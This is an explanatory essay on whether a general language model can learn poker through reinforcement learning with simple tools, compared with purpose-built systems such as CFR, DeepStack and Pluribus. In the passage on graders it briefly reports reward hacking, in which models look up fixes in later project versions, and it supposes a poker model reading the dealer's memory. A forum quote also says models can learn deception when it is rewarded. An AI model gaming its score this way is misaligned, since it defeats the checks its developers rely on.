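# Can a general language model learn a narrow skill in a reinforcement-learning environment?

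## What it means to train a language model inside a task environment

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers now train such models further by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks in a software environment, the environment scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The method first became common in mathematics and programming. It is less clear how far it can improve a general model at one narrow skill, such as a card game. A short exchange about poker on the technology forum Hacker News shows where people disagree.

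On 28 October, SweetSoftPillow (2025), in *Poker Tournament for LLMs*, posted a link to PokerBattle.ai, where nine general-purpose models were playing Texas hold'em against one another with $100,000 of play money each. Nobody had trained them for the event, and they had no calculator or code to run. OpenAI's o3 finished first, $36,691 ahead, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. In the discussion under SweetSoftPillow's link, Elliott Clark, who wrote the open-source poker software rs-poker, said this was the wrong approach. A reader, Tostino, asked why an RL environment with a few simple tools would not let a language model specialise in poker. Clark answered that an RL environment was needed, but that the model should probably be purpose-built too.

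Both wanted an environment but disagreed about what to train in it. Can a model first trained to predict text in general learn to play well through practice and a few tools, or does the game need a system designed for it from the start? If such a system exists, should the language model call it or write it?

### From predicting text to being scored

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer splits a huge corpus of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training then adjusts the model's weights, its billions of internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) class this as behaviour cloning in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, since the model copies what people wrote. The corpus includes plenty of writing about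 poker, such as rules, strategy articles and forum arguments about single hands. But the training objective rewards accurate prediction of the text, regardless of whether the advice in it is good.

Supervised fine-tuning uses much the same arithmetic on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, each a prompt with a response worth imitating. For poker, the examples could be thousands of situations paired with the choices of a solver, a program that computes near-optimal play. Zhang and colleagues note that it is difficult to get enough high-quality examples.

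In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of learning from demonstrations, and it receives only a score for each one. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and they call one complete attempt an episode. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as maximising the expected score over the episodes that the policy produces. The basic method calculates which change to the weights would make the actions in an episode more probable, then multiplies that change by the score.

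In much of the early RL on language models, each episode was a single step in which the model answered one prompt and received one score. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with "agentic" RL, in which an episode runs over many steps and the model sees only part of the situation. Poker is agentic in this sense, since the model has to act without seeing the opponent's cards.

### One training step

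Suppose the environment sets up a two-player poker hand in which all the shared cards are on the table and each player has put two big blinds into the pot. (The big blind is a fixed forced bet that players use as a unit of money.) The prompt gives the model its own cards, the shared cards, the betting so far and the legal actions. The model writes some reasoning. It may then make a tool call, which is a request to an outside program. For example, it could have a code interpreter count how many of the 990 hands the opponent might hold would beat its own. The environment runs the code and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing until it names an action, such as a bet of two big blinds. The environment carries out the bet, plays the opponent's reply and returns the new situation. When the hand ends, the grader reports how much the model won or lost.

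The model outputs both reasoning and tool calls as tokens, so a single training objective covers both. The model can also learn whether to use the interpreter.

The training program then runs the model on the same prompt again. The episodes differ because software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Xi and colleagues ran eight episodes per task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports sampling sixteen answers per question.

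A widely used way to turn the scores into a training signal is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares each episode with the others in its group. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for the "advantage" A of episode i in a group of G episodes with rewards r:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here is an invented group of four, with rewards in big blinds. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 5.

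| Episode | What happened | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model bets 8, opponent calls, model wins | +10 | +7 | +1.4 |
| 2 | Model bets 2, opponent calls, model wins | +4 | +1 | +0.2 |
| 3 | Model bets 4, opponent folds | +2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | Model bets 2, opponent raises, model folds | −4 | −7 | −1.4 |

Episode 3 made money and still gets a negative advantage, because the other episodes did better on average. (The standard deviation here divides the squared differences by four. Some software divides by three, which would shrink the largest advantage to about 1.2; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

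The update makes the tokens of episodes 1 and 2 more probable and those of episodes 3 and 4 less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when only the final outcome earns a score, every token in an episode carries the same advantage. In the poker example, episodes 2 and 4 open with the same bet, but the update makes it slightly more probable in episode 2 and much less probable in episode 4. Whether the bet was good becomes clear only from the average over a great many groups. Two other terms in the objective keep a single update from changing the model too much. One removes the gain from changing an output's probability beyond a set ratio, and the other penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek used large batches, generating 8,192 outputs at a time, sixteen for each of 512 questions.

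Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. When sixteen attempts are each scored right or wrong and eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two of the later methods that change this. Dr. GRPO drops the division, and DAPO discards prompts on which every attempt failed.

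Discarding those prompts loses nothing, because equal scores make every advantage zero and leave the model nothing to learn from. Early in 2026, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the field for the research organisation Epoch AI. Several said that a model should succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Getting a model to find a good move that it almost never tries is known as the exploration problem, which is partly why Clark has doubts.

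### What an environment contains

An RL environment must supply a task, a set of permitted actions, a grader, and software that determines the effect of each action. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the task is to fix a bug in a software project, the actions are reading files, editing them and running commands, and the grader runs the project's tests. In another, the model searches a replica of a holiday-rental website for the cheapest two-bedroom listing on given dates. One replica of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks.

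OpenEnv, an open-source project, offers a common interface for task environments. A training program calls `reset` to start an episode and `step` to submit an action, and gets back an observation, a numerical reward and a flag for whether the episode is over. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) illustrates this with the word game Wordle, in which the model submits a five-letter guess, learns which letters are right, and sees the target word only if it guesses it. A poker environment would have much the same interface, but its author has to decide which cards to show, which bet sizes to allow and which tools to provide.

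In a poker environment, the author must also choose the opponent, because a chip count measures success only against that opponent, whereas a test suite gives the same result no matter who wrote the code. A model trained against a player who folds too often will learn to bluff too much. In self-play, the model plays against copies of itself, which avoids a fixed weak opponent but means that the opponent changes as the model improves.

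Graders can also give wrong scores. The OpenEnv maintainers describe a project that trained a model to paint with code, in which a rendering timeout returned a score of zero, as if the painting had been bad. If four equally good paintings deserve a score of 1 and one times out, the formula gives that one an advantage of about −1.7 and the other three +0.6, and these differences are only noise. The developer changed the environment to leave such attempts out of the group. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried more about reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task. One described models looking up the solution in later versions of the project they were meant to repair. A model could cheat in a similar way in a poker environment if its code interpreter could read the dealer's memory.

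Barber and Denain describe RL environments as central to how the leading laboratories train their models, and say that office work, such as expense reports and customer databases, is growing quickly alongside code. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. In July 2026, Dina reported that Bespoke Labs, which builds environments, had raised $40 million from backers including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

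Total spending is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three to five times into 2026. Wing is an investor in Bespoke Labs and has no obvious reason to understate the market, so the $1 billion is best read as a plan that was discussed. Either sum is small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

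### The poker needed to follow the argument

In Texas hold'em each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in stages. Players bet before the first shared cards and after each stage. A player can fold and give up the hand, call to match a bet, or raise it, and in the no-limit game a raise can be any amount up to everything the player has. The best five-card hand at the end wins the pot, but a player also wins if everyone else folds, which makes bluffing possible.

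A hand's equity is the share of the pot it would win on average if the betting stopped and the players turned over their cards. Suppose all the shared cards have been dealt, the pot holds $100 and the opponent bets $50. Calling risks $50 to win $150, so on average it breaks even at 25% equity and loses money below that.

To work out that equity, a player estimates the opponent's range, which is all the hands the opponent could hold given the betting so far, with the probability of each. Suppose that before the bet the opponent had a strong hand 20% of the time, a middling one 50% and a weak one 30%, and that they would make this bet with 90% of the strong hands, 20% of the middling ones and 30% of the weak ones. Multiplying these gives weights of 0.18 for a strong hand, 0.10 for a middling one and 0.09 for a weak one, so the chance that the opponent's hand is weak is 0.09 / 0.37, or about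 24%. A player who can beat only the weak hands should narrowly fold. If the opponent bet a third of the weak hands, the figure would be 26% and calling would be right. Many poker decisions are this close, which is why accuracy matters so much in the dispute.

Strong players also vary their actions deliberately, and rock-paper-scissors shows why. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who notices and plays paper. If the player chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average profit of a quarter of a stake per round. But if the player picks each option at random a third of the time, every reply earns zero on average. Choosing at random with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Equilibrium play, which poker players call game-theory-optimal (GTO), is play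 that no opponent can profit from countering.

The same logic applies to bluffing. In the example above, the caller needed to win one time in four. If exactly a quarter of the opponent's bets are bluffs, a player who beats only the bluffs earns the same by calling as by folding, and so can't exploit the opponent. That player should always fold if the opponent never bluffs and always call if the opponent bluffs constantly. To keep bluffs at a quarter of all bets, a player usually has to vary unpredictably between betting and checking some hands.

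Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays rock. In poker, it wins less from a weak player than a strategy aimed at that player's mistakes would. A commenter in SweetSoftPillow's thread pointed out that equilibrium play is guaranteed not to lose on average only when there are two players. Another replied that programs built on the same principle tend to do well at larger tables anyway.

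Poker researchers measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands, written bb/100; 1 bb/100 equals 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand (10 mbb/hand). The blinds at PokerBattle.ai were $10 and $20, according to tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament*, so o3's profit came to about 1,835 big blinds. If it played 4,000 hands, that would be 46 bb/100, but luck far outweighs skill over so short a run. A commenter in the same thread with a doctorate in algorithmic game theory cited a match involving the poker program Claudico, after which researchers warned that even 80,000 hands may not separate players of considerably different skill. The tournament is therefore very weak evidence of which model played best, and no evidence of what training could have added.

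### Three questions inside the word "transfer"

People on both sides of this dispute talk about whether skill "transfers", and the word covers at least three different things.

One question is whether general knowledge helps with the narrow task. A pretrained model can already rank a flush above a straight and can probably explain why a bet might be a bluff. A network starting from random weights has to learn everything through play. The pretrained model's head start could be large, it could disappear after enough training, or habits learned from mediocre advice could hurt its play. A fair test would give the same training to a pretrained model and an untrained one.

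A different question is whether skill extends to harder cases of the same task, such as from small stacks of chips to large ones or from two players to six. Xi and colleagues tested this with a small open model in WebShop, a simulated online shop. After the model trained on only the easy shopping tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100.

Cross-environment transfer occurs when training in one environment improves a model's results in others it never trained in. When Xi and colleagues trained the same model on the full set of WebShop tasks, its shopping score rose by 58 points. Its average gain across four other environments was just under 5 points, and it got slightly worse in one of them, a set of simulated household chores.

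Any combination of these is possible. Tostino asked only whether a language model could learn to play poker well. If a model did so but got no better at chess or negotiation, that would still settle the question in Tostino's favour, though it would weaken the commercial case for starting from a general model.

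## The case that an environment with simple tools is enough

Clark had written that a language model would need to do arithmetic, lie and act at random, and that current models could do none of these. Tostino replied in SweetSoftPillow's thread that a model could use a calculator for any sums it couldn't do unaided and a secure random generator to pick between options. Tostino also wrote that models were already "very capable of deception", especially if training rewarded it, and concluded that a fairly simple training setup should get a model to play "quite well".

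The first two answers are good because each gives a task to a program that does it perfectly. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two options with stated probabilities. A random-number tool cut their average error from 16–19 percentage points to 1–3.

Deception matters less than either side suggested. Clark used "lying" to mean playing a range, which is betting in a way that fits many possible hands. Another reader questioned whether poker involves lying at all. A bluff is a bet with a weak hand. The rules allow it and the player need not say anything false, but it is difficult to bluff at the right rate.

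### What practice would add to a pretrained model

The three answers rest on a more general argument, which starts from what the model learned in pretraining. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, report that leading models can explain pot odds and how often a player must defend against a bet, yet lose heavily when they play. When ordinary code read the cards for the models and supplied expert-written rules for each situation, their losses to a strong program fell by 49–61%, with no change to the weights. Li and colleagues infer that the models had the knowledge but often applied the wrong principle. The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, because the rules also gave the models new information. But the rules alone did worse than the rules and a model together, so the model contributed something.

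If the model's problem is choosing among things it already knows, RL looks like the right fix, because it makes the better of the model's existing habits more frequent. Poker suits this approach because a player can only fold, check, call, bet or raise, so nearly every kind of move will come up during training without the model having to invent one. A commenter in the thread added that imprecision matters less in poker than in chess. A tiny difference between two chess positions can turn a winning move into a blunder, while calling slightly too often in poker usually loses only a little money.

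The score then provides what the text lacks, because chips won and lost give the model a reason to prefer good advice to bad.

Game researchers long doubted that ordinary RL could use that signal when players hide information from each other, so they built special methods for such games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested this doubt in over 7,000 training runs. The special methods did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. This result removes the doubt about the training method, but none of the players was a language model, so it remains open whether the method suits language models.

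Models can also learn when to use their tools without being told. In *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025), mathematical models practised with a code interpreter and earned reward only for correct answers. The share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps. Penalising code that failed to run did not improve results, perhaps because it encouraged overly simple programs. *ReTool* (2025) reports that models also learned to call the interpreter earlier and to correct their own code.

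There is a theoretical reason to expect tools to matter this much. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, start from an earlier theorem that RL on text alone cannot produce an answer to which the original model gave zero probability. They then consider a problem whose solution includes the m-bit output of a random function. A model without tools can only guess the output, with probability 2^−m of being right, while a model that can call the function reads it. They also make the more practical point that a loop of a few dozen tokens can check ten million cases, while a model writing out every check in words would run out of tokens. Counting how many of 990 possible hands beat one's own is a smaller task of the same kind.

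*Let LLMs Wander* (Fiorucci, 2026) shows most of the recipe working on tic-tac-toe, a game simple enough to inspect. A model with 2.6 billion weights, which could barely play at first, imitated 200 examples from the larger GPT-5 Mini and then practised against opponents of adjustable strength. After one round of RL it drew 85 of 100 games against perfect play, and after another it did better than GPT-5 Mini against the same opponent. So training on a score can make a model better than the one it imitated. But tic-tac-toe doesn't test the hard part of poker, because it has no hidden information and players never need to randomise.

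### One bluffing decision

Suppose all five shared cards are on the table, the pot holds 100 chips, and the model may check or bet exactly 100. Given the betting so far, it could hold any of 27 equally likely hands. Twelve are strong and beat everything the opponent might have, and fifteen are weak and beat nothing. If the model checks, the players turn over their cards. If it bets, the opponent can call or fold.

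Let b be the share of the model's bets that are bluffs. A call wins 200 chips against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses 100 against a strong hand. The opponent earns the same by calling as by folding when

200b − 100(1 − b) = 0, so b = 1/3.

For the half-pot bet in the earlier example, the share was a quarter.

Now let c be the probability that the opponent calls. A bluff wins the 100 in the pot if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls, so bluffing earns the same as checking a weak hand when

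100(1 − c) − 100c = 0, so c = 1/2.

If the opponent called less often, the model could profit by betting every weak hand. So each player uses the frequency that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing theirs.

The model should bet all twelve strong hands, because against an opponent who calls half the time, each earns an average of 150 if bet and 100 if checked. Strong hands must make up two thirds of all bets, so the model should bet 18 hands in total, six of them bluffs. There are fifteen candidates for those six bluffs, so it should bluff with each candidate with probability 0.4.

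Here is how the work divides when the model holds one of the weak hands:

| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the cards, the pot and the legal bet | Model | Weak hand, pot 100, bet 100 |
| List the hands it could hold after this betting | Model | 12 strong, 15 weak |
| Decide which sums to do | Model | The equations above |
| 100 / (100 + 100 + 100) | Calculator | 1/3 of bets are bluffs |
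| 12 × (1/3) / (2/3) | Calculator | 6 bluffing hands |
| 6 / 15 | Calculator | Bluff with probability 0.4 |
| Draw a number between 0 and 1 | Random generator | 0.27 |
| Compare it with 0.4 and act | Model | Bet 100 |

Had the draw been 0.83, the model would have checked. With a strong hand it would have bet without drawing. (Strictly, it could manage without the generator here by always bluffing with the same six weak hands, since the deal already randomises which hand it holds. But then it would have to keep to that list.)

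Let p be the probability that the model bluffs with a weak hand. Over the 27 hands, it wins a total of 1,200 + 1,500p chips against an opponent who always folds and 2,400 − 1,500p against one who always calls. A clever opponent picks the strategy that leaves the model with less. The model's best guarantee is therefore at p = 0.4, where the two totals are equal and it wins about 67 chips a hand on average. If it never bluffs, the guarantee drops to 44, and if it bluffs with every weak hand, to 33.

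### What the argument assumes

The calculator did three easy divisions. The example supplied the important input, the split of 12 strong hands to 15 weak ones. If a model incorrectly recalled 18 strong hands in its range, the same calculator would return a bluffing probability of 0.6, and the model's guaranteed profit would fall from 67 chips to 56.

In a real game the model has to know that range for itself. Once five shared cards are showing, there are 1,081 two-card hands a player could hold, and how likely each one is depends on what the model would have done with it in every earlier round. The model made those choices for only the hand it held, so it would have to predict what it would have done with the others, and then play consistently with that prediction. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models still struggled to work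 out ranges precisely even after training on expert-style explanations and feedback from a solver.

A supporter can answer that no explicit list is necessary. One commenter observed that a language model already produces probabilities from which software draws each token, so training could move the probability of "bet" directly to 0.4. That would be enough in principle, but a model that reasons first has often chosen an action before it names one. In Foster's tests, reasoning made choices more predictable, and several models worked out the correct mixture but then reasoned their way to a single option. Some also ignored the random generator when it was available. Another commenter suggested that the model state its probabilities and ordinary code draw the action, which avoids both problems, though the model still has to state the right probabilities.

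The argument also assumes that the model reads its cards and the board correctly, which isn't certain. *PokerSkill*, by Li and colleagues, quotes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four with two more fours on the board, but reasoned as though it held a king and a queen with no pair. This assumption is the easiest to satisfy, because a program that names the player's best hand is about as simple as a calculator, and the environment could print its output in every prompt. It would be harder for the environment to print what the opponent's betting implies.

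The most demanding assumption is that a model can learn a frequency from a score. If the opponent calls 40% of the time, each bluff earns 20 chips on average, and the most profitable policy is to bluff with every weak hand. If the opponent calls 60% of the time, the best policy is never to bluff. At exactly 50%, every bluffing rate earns the same, so the score doesn't favor a bluffing rate of 0.4. That rate can therefore be the single best answer only when the opponent adapts to the model's play.

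Luck makes even the available lessons hard to learn. Each bluff wins or loses 100 chips, so it takes about 100 bluffs in the same spot to distinguish an average edge of 20 chips from chance (at two standard errors). If the opponent calls 48% of the time, the edge is 4 chips and it takes about 2,500 bluffs. The model must also generalise from one spot to others, since it will rarely meet the same spot twice.

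Self-play provides an opponent that adapts, but the two sides can cycle through strategies without settling. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that drifts towards rock leads its copy to play paper, which makes scissors the better choice, and so on. The usual remedy is entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping choices varied. Rudolph and colleagues note that the settings known to work in these games use more of it than is normal in single-player RL. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that one method of this general kind approaches an equilibrium, slightly altered by the regularisation, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. So it is possible in principle to learn from a score how often to make each choice, but the proof doesn't establish that a language model will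 do so with a practical amount of compute.

Early evidence is mixed. Dai and colleagues trained a small model by imitation and then by self-play, with only the outcome of each game as reward. It improved in Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, but got worse in Leduc hold'em, a somewhat larger game. The model had no tools, so the experiment tested only the outcome reward. In *SpinGPT*, Maugin reports a language model that picks the theoretically best action about four times in five, but its RL stage used hands from a solver.

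A model can also learn to play badly from its practice opponent, even when that opponent plays perfectly. In one of Fiorucci's early runs, the tic-tac-toe opponent always took the first free square among equally good moves. The trained model played very well against it but badly against Fiorucci, because it had memorised that opponent's habits. Training only against perfect opponents also made the model so defensive that it failed to take advantage of mistakes.

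### What would refute it

Low exploitability would be better evidence for this view than victories over weak opponents, which would count for little. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as the average winnings of a perfect counter-strategy that plays each seat half the time, so it is zero for equilibrium play. They released software that computes it exactly, in under two minutes, for five games with millions of distinct situations.

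A fair test would use a game of that kind. The language model would get an accurate description of the state, a calculator, a random generator and a long period of well-regularised self-play. A small network would train by the same method, starting from random weights. If the small network's exploitability fell close to zero while the language model's stayed high, and neither more practice nor a larger model closed the gap, the view that simple tools are enough would be wrong. If both stayed high, the training would more likely be at fault than the choice of a language model.

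Tostino's list of tools included a small code environment, which a model could use to write a solver. Before such a test begins, the tester has to limit what the code may do, or the result will support a different view. The tester also has to define "quite well" with a number, because a model could beat most human players and still be far from equilibrium.

Full no-limit hold'em is too large for an exact calculation of the model's exploitability, so the tester could instead freeze the trained model and train a second program solely to beat it. The second program's winnings would be a lower bound on the model's exploitability. A large win would therefore be strong evidence against the view, but a failure to win might only mean that the second program was weak.

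## The case for models built for one game

Clark agreed with Tostino that a machine-learning model needs an RL environment to solve poker, but objected to starting with a language model. In SweetSoftPillow's thread, Clark wrote that general-purpose models trained on text are bad at arithmetic and accuracy and "struggle to stay on task while exploring". Clark's alternative would also have a purpose-built program around it to explore the game.

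Clark's proposed model has much in common with a language model. Clark had in mind BERT, a 2018 Google design that uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each item in a sequence to the others, but would train it on sequences of cards and bets. Clark had begun writing an environment and some learning players, but gave no results for such a model.

Clark worried about accuracy in bets as well as sums. A bet of 9.2 big blinds might make money because players with weaker hands call it, while a bet of 9.8 might make them fold. Clark also thought poker needs a different kind of input from chess. Both chess players can see the position, and the difficulty is judging who stands better. In poker, the position includes the hands each player might hold, so the difficulty is knowing what the position is.

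### The size of the game and the consistency of a strategy

When another reader suggested that language models are large enough to weigh many possible actions at once, Clark pointed to the size of the game. In a nine-player game, each player may have to act up to six times before the first shared cards appear, and can bet almost any amount. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a poker program of that name, reports that even the two-player game has more than 10^160 decision points. Go has about 10^170, and two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes has just under 10^14.

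The commenter with a doctorate in algorithmic game theory, michalsustr, raised a different problem. Strong programs work out each decision as it arises, so they need some way to keep those decisions consistent with a single strategy. Suppose a player bets only strong hands after the fourth shared card. After the fifth, the player analyzes the hand afresh, assumes a range of hands that still includes weak ones, and decides that a third of bets should be bluffs. Each decision is reasonable on its own assumptions, but the player has no weak hands left to bluff with, so an opponent who notices can fold every time.

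Another commenter, bluecalm, replied that a poker player, like a chess player, needs only the best move for the current state, except that in poker the "move" is a set of probabilities. Bluecalm said a model could learn these from a solver's output. Michalsustr answered that play would soon reach situations missing from the training data. Bluecalm then agreed that consistency was a real problem, but thought a language model might learn patterns general enough to deal with it. Bluecalm also said that professionals are often unhappy with a computed strategy that is 0.5% from equilibrium, so there may be little room for error.

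### Learning from regret

Clark said counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) was still the best method for poker. Brown and Sandholm's 2019 paper, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, reports that every competitive Texas hold'em program from at least the previous six years used some form of CFR.

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) begins with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn, leaving the player one dollar better off, and scissors would have won, leaving the player two dollars better off. The regrets for rock, paper and scissors are therefore 0, 1 and 2. Regret matching makes the probability of each action proportional to its regret, so the probabilities for the next game are 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

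Suppose the player then happens to choose scissors and loses to rock. The new regrets are 1, 2 and 0, which bring the totals to 1, 3 and 2. The next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. (Actions with negative totals get probability zero. If no total is positive, the player chooses evenly.)

An opponent who knew this rule could predict the player's bias and exploit it. But a program can safely use the rule to calculate a strategy in advance, by playing both sides and updating them after every round. The strategies swing from round to round, but their average approaches an equilibrium in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Neller and Lanctot say that people often mistakenly expect the final strategy to be the good one.

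CFR applies regret matching to games with several decisions. The program keeps separate totals for each situation a player can distinguish, defined by the player's own cards and the betting so far. It then works as follows:

1. Give every legal action in every situation the same probability.
2. Calculate what each action would earn on average if both players followed their current strategies afterwards.
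3. Subtract what the current mixture of actions earns. The difference is the action's regret.
4. Multiply the regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to this situation, as if the player had deliberately steered towards it.
5. Add the result to the running total, use regret matching to set new probabilities, and repeat from step 2.
6. After many rounds, return the average strategy.

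Kuhn poker is small enough to follow by hand. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck of three, numbered 1 to 3. A player can pass or bet one more chip, and passing after a bet gives up the pot. There are only 12 situations, and the table shows the one in which the first player holds the 1 and must decide whether to bluff.

| Round | Probability of betting | Average result of passing | Average result of betting | Total regret afterwards (pass, bet) |
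|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −1.25 | −0.5 | −0.375, +0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −1 | −2 | +0.625, +0.375 |
| 3 | 37.5% | | | |

In round 1 the opponent folds half the time with any card, so bluffing loses less than passing. The program therefore bluffs every time in round 2. But the opponent's strategy has changed too, and now calls with both the 2 and the 3, so each bluff loses two chips. By round 3 the bluffing rate is down to 37.5%. At equilibrium it is never more than a third. (The weight from step 4 is the same in every round here, so the table leaves it out.)

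In the RL recipe for language models, the grader scores only the actions that the model tried. CFR also calculates what the other actions would have earned, which it can do because the program has both players' strategies. In the earlier bluffing example, a learner needed about 2,500 bluffs to detect an edge of 4 chips, but a calculation over all possible hands would find that edge in one pass.

### Adding value estimates and search

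Full no-limit hold'em is too big for this calculation, so programmers used to shrink it by treating similar hands as identical and allowing only a few bet sizes. This method, called abstraction, cut 10^160 situations to around 10^14, but the resulting programs had serious weaknesses. Moravčík and colleagues report that one of them, Claudico, lost to professionals by 9.1 bb/100 in 2015. They also cite tests in which a program designed to find weaknesses beat each of four abstraction-based programs by over 300 bb/100, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 75 bb/100.

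Chess programs look some moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach, rather than calculating the whole game. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned these estimates by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes its neural network, which takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an expected result. The search uses both to decide which lines to examine. After each game, training moves the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its expected results towards the game's actual result. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better training targets.

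The same kind of search fails in poker, for a reason that Brown and Sandholm illustrate with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one player chooses in secret before the other. The first player's program looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will reply with equilibrium play, choosing each option a third of the time. Every option then has a value of zero, so the program could choose rock every time, and a real opponent would switch to paper. The search can't rely on one number per situation, because a situation's value depends on how often the player's strategy leads there with each hidden hand or action.

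Whenever DeepStack has to act, it uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to solve the next part of the poker hand. A neural network takes both players' ranges, meaning the probability of each hand they might hold, and estimates what every possible hand is worth beyond that point. To keep its play consistent, DeepStack carries forward its own range and a limit on how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand, which the new solution must respect. The main networks are small, with seven layers of 500 units, and were trained on 11 million randomly generated situations that a solver had worked out.

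Moravčík and colleagues proved that the resulting exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε bounds the error in the value estimates, T is the number of CFR rounds per decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. Running four times as many rounds halves the second term, but only better estimates reduce the first. In practice DeepStack considers just a few bet sizes, so that one graphics card can solve each situation in under five seconds. That shortcut voids the proof.

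Pluribus, a six-player poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, first computes a rough strategy for the whole game, then refines it by searching during play. The search assumes that each player might continue with the rough strategy or with one of three variants, which fold, call or raise more often. According to Facebook (2019), Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could hold before acting on the one it has, which keeps its betting balanced.

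### What purpose-built players achieved and cost

GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program, is the strongest poker player that researchers can readily test against. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes the program, which combines equilibrium calculation with deep learning and was trained on hundreds of millions of hands of self-play. The table compares it with earlier systems. A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour, and shogi is a Japanese game related to chess.

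| System | Result | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Beat four professional specialists at two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017 | Over 15 million core-hours | Moravčík and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| DeepStack | Won 49 bb/100 from 33 professionals over 44,852 two-player hands | 11 million solved training situations | Moravčík and colleagues |
| Pluribus | Won about 5 bb/100 from professionals over 10,000 six-player hands | 12,400 core-hours, about $144 | Facebook; Brown and Sandholm |
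| GTO Wizard AI | Won 19.4 bb/100 from Slumbot, a former champion program, over 150,000 two-player hands | Not stated | Provost and colleagues |
| AlphaZero | Won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against the program Stockfish; also beat leading programs at shogi and Go | 5,000 specialised chips for self-play and 64 for training; passed Stockfish in four hours | Silver and colleagues |

DeepStack's margin is very large, since professionals consider 5 bb/100 a sizable win rate. But its opponents only had to describe themselves as professionals, and just 11 of the 33 finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack won 39 bb/100 against those 11 after a correction for luck, and its wins against ten of them were statistically significant.

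Pluribus faced stronger opposition. Carnegie Mellon University says that each of the 13 professionals in the main experiment had won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus's win rate in that experiment was also corrected for luck, and a player with no edge would do as well about 2% of the time. In a separate test, three professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Together they lost 2.3 bb/100. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, lost only 0.5, with a standard error of 1.0.

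GTO Wizard sells poker training, so it benefits if its program looks strong, but 150,000 hands is a large sample. The best untrained language model in Provost and colleagues' tests lost to the program by 16 big blinds per 100 hands.

Pluribus also shows that a player built for one game can be cheap. At Pluribus's price per core-hour, Libratus would have cost roughly $174,000. Facebook credits better algorithms for Pluribus's low cost, but these took a long time to develop. Sandholm's group had worked on strategic reasoning for 16 years. The computing bill leaves out most of the expense of inventing a method, though later developers can use the published ideas for free.

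### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

In two-player poker, a player who follows an exact equilibrium strategy and alternates seats with the opponent is guaranteed not to lose on average. Programs for the full no-limit game only approximate an equilibrium, so the guarantee is also approximate.

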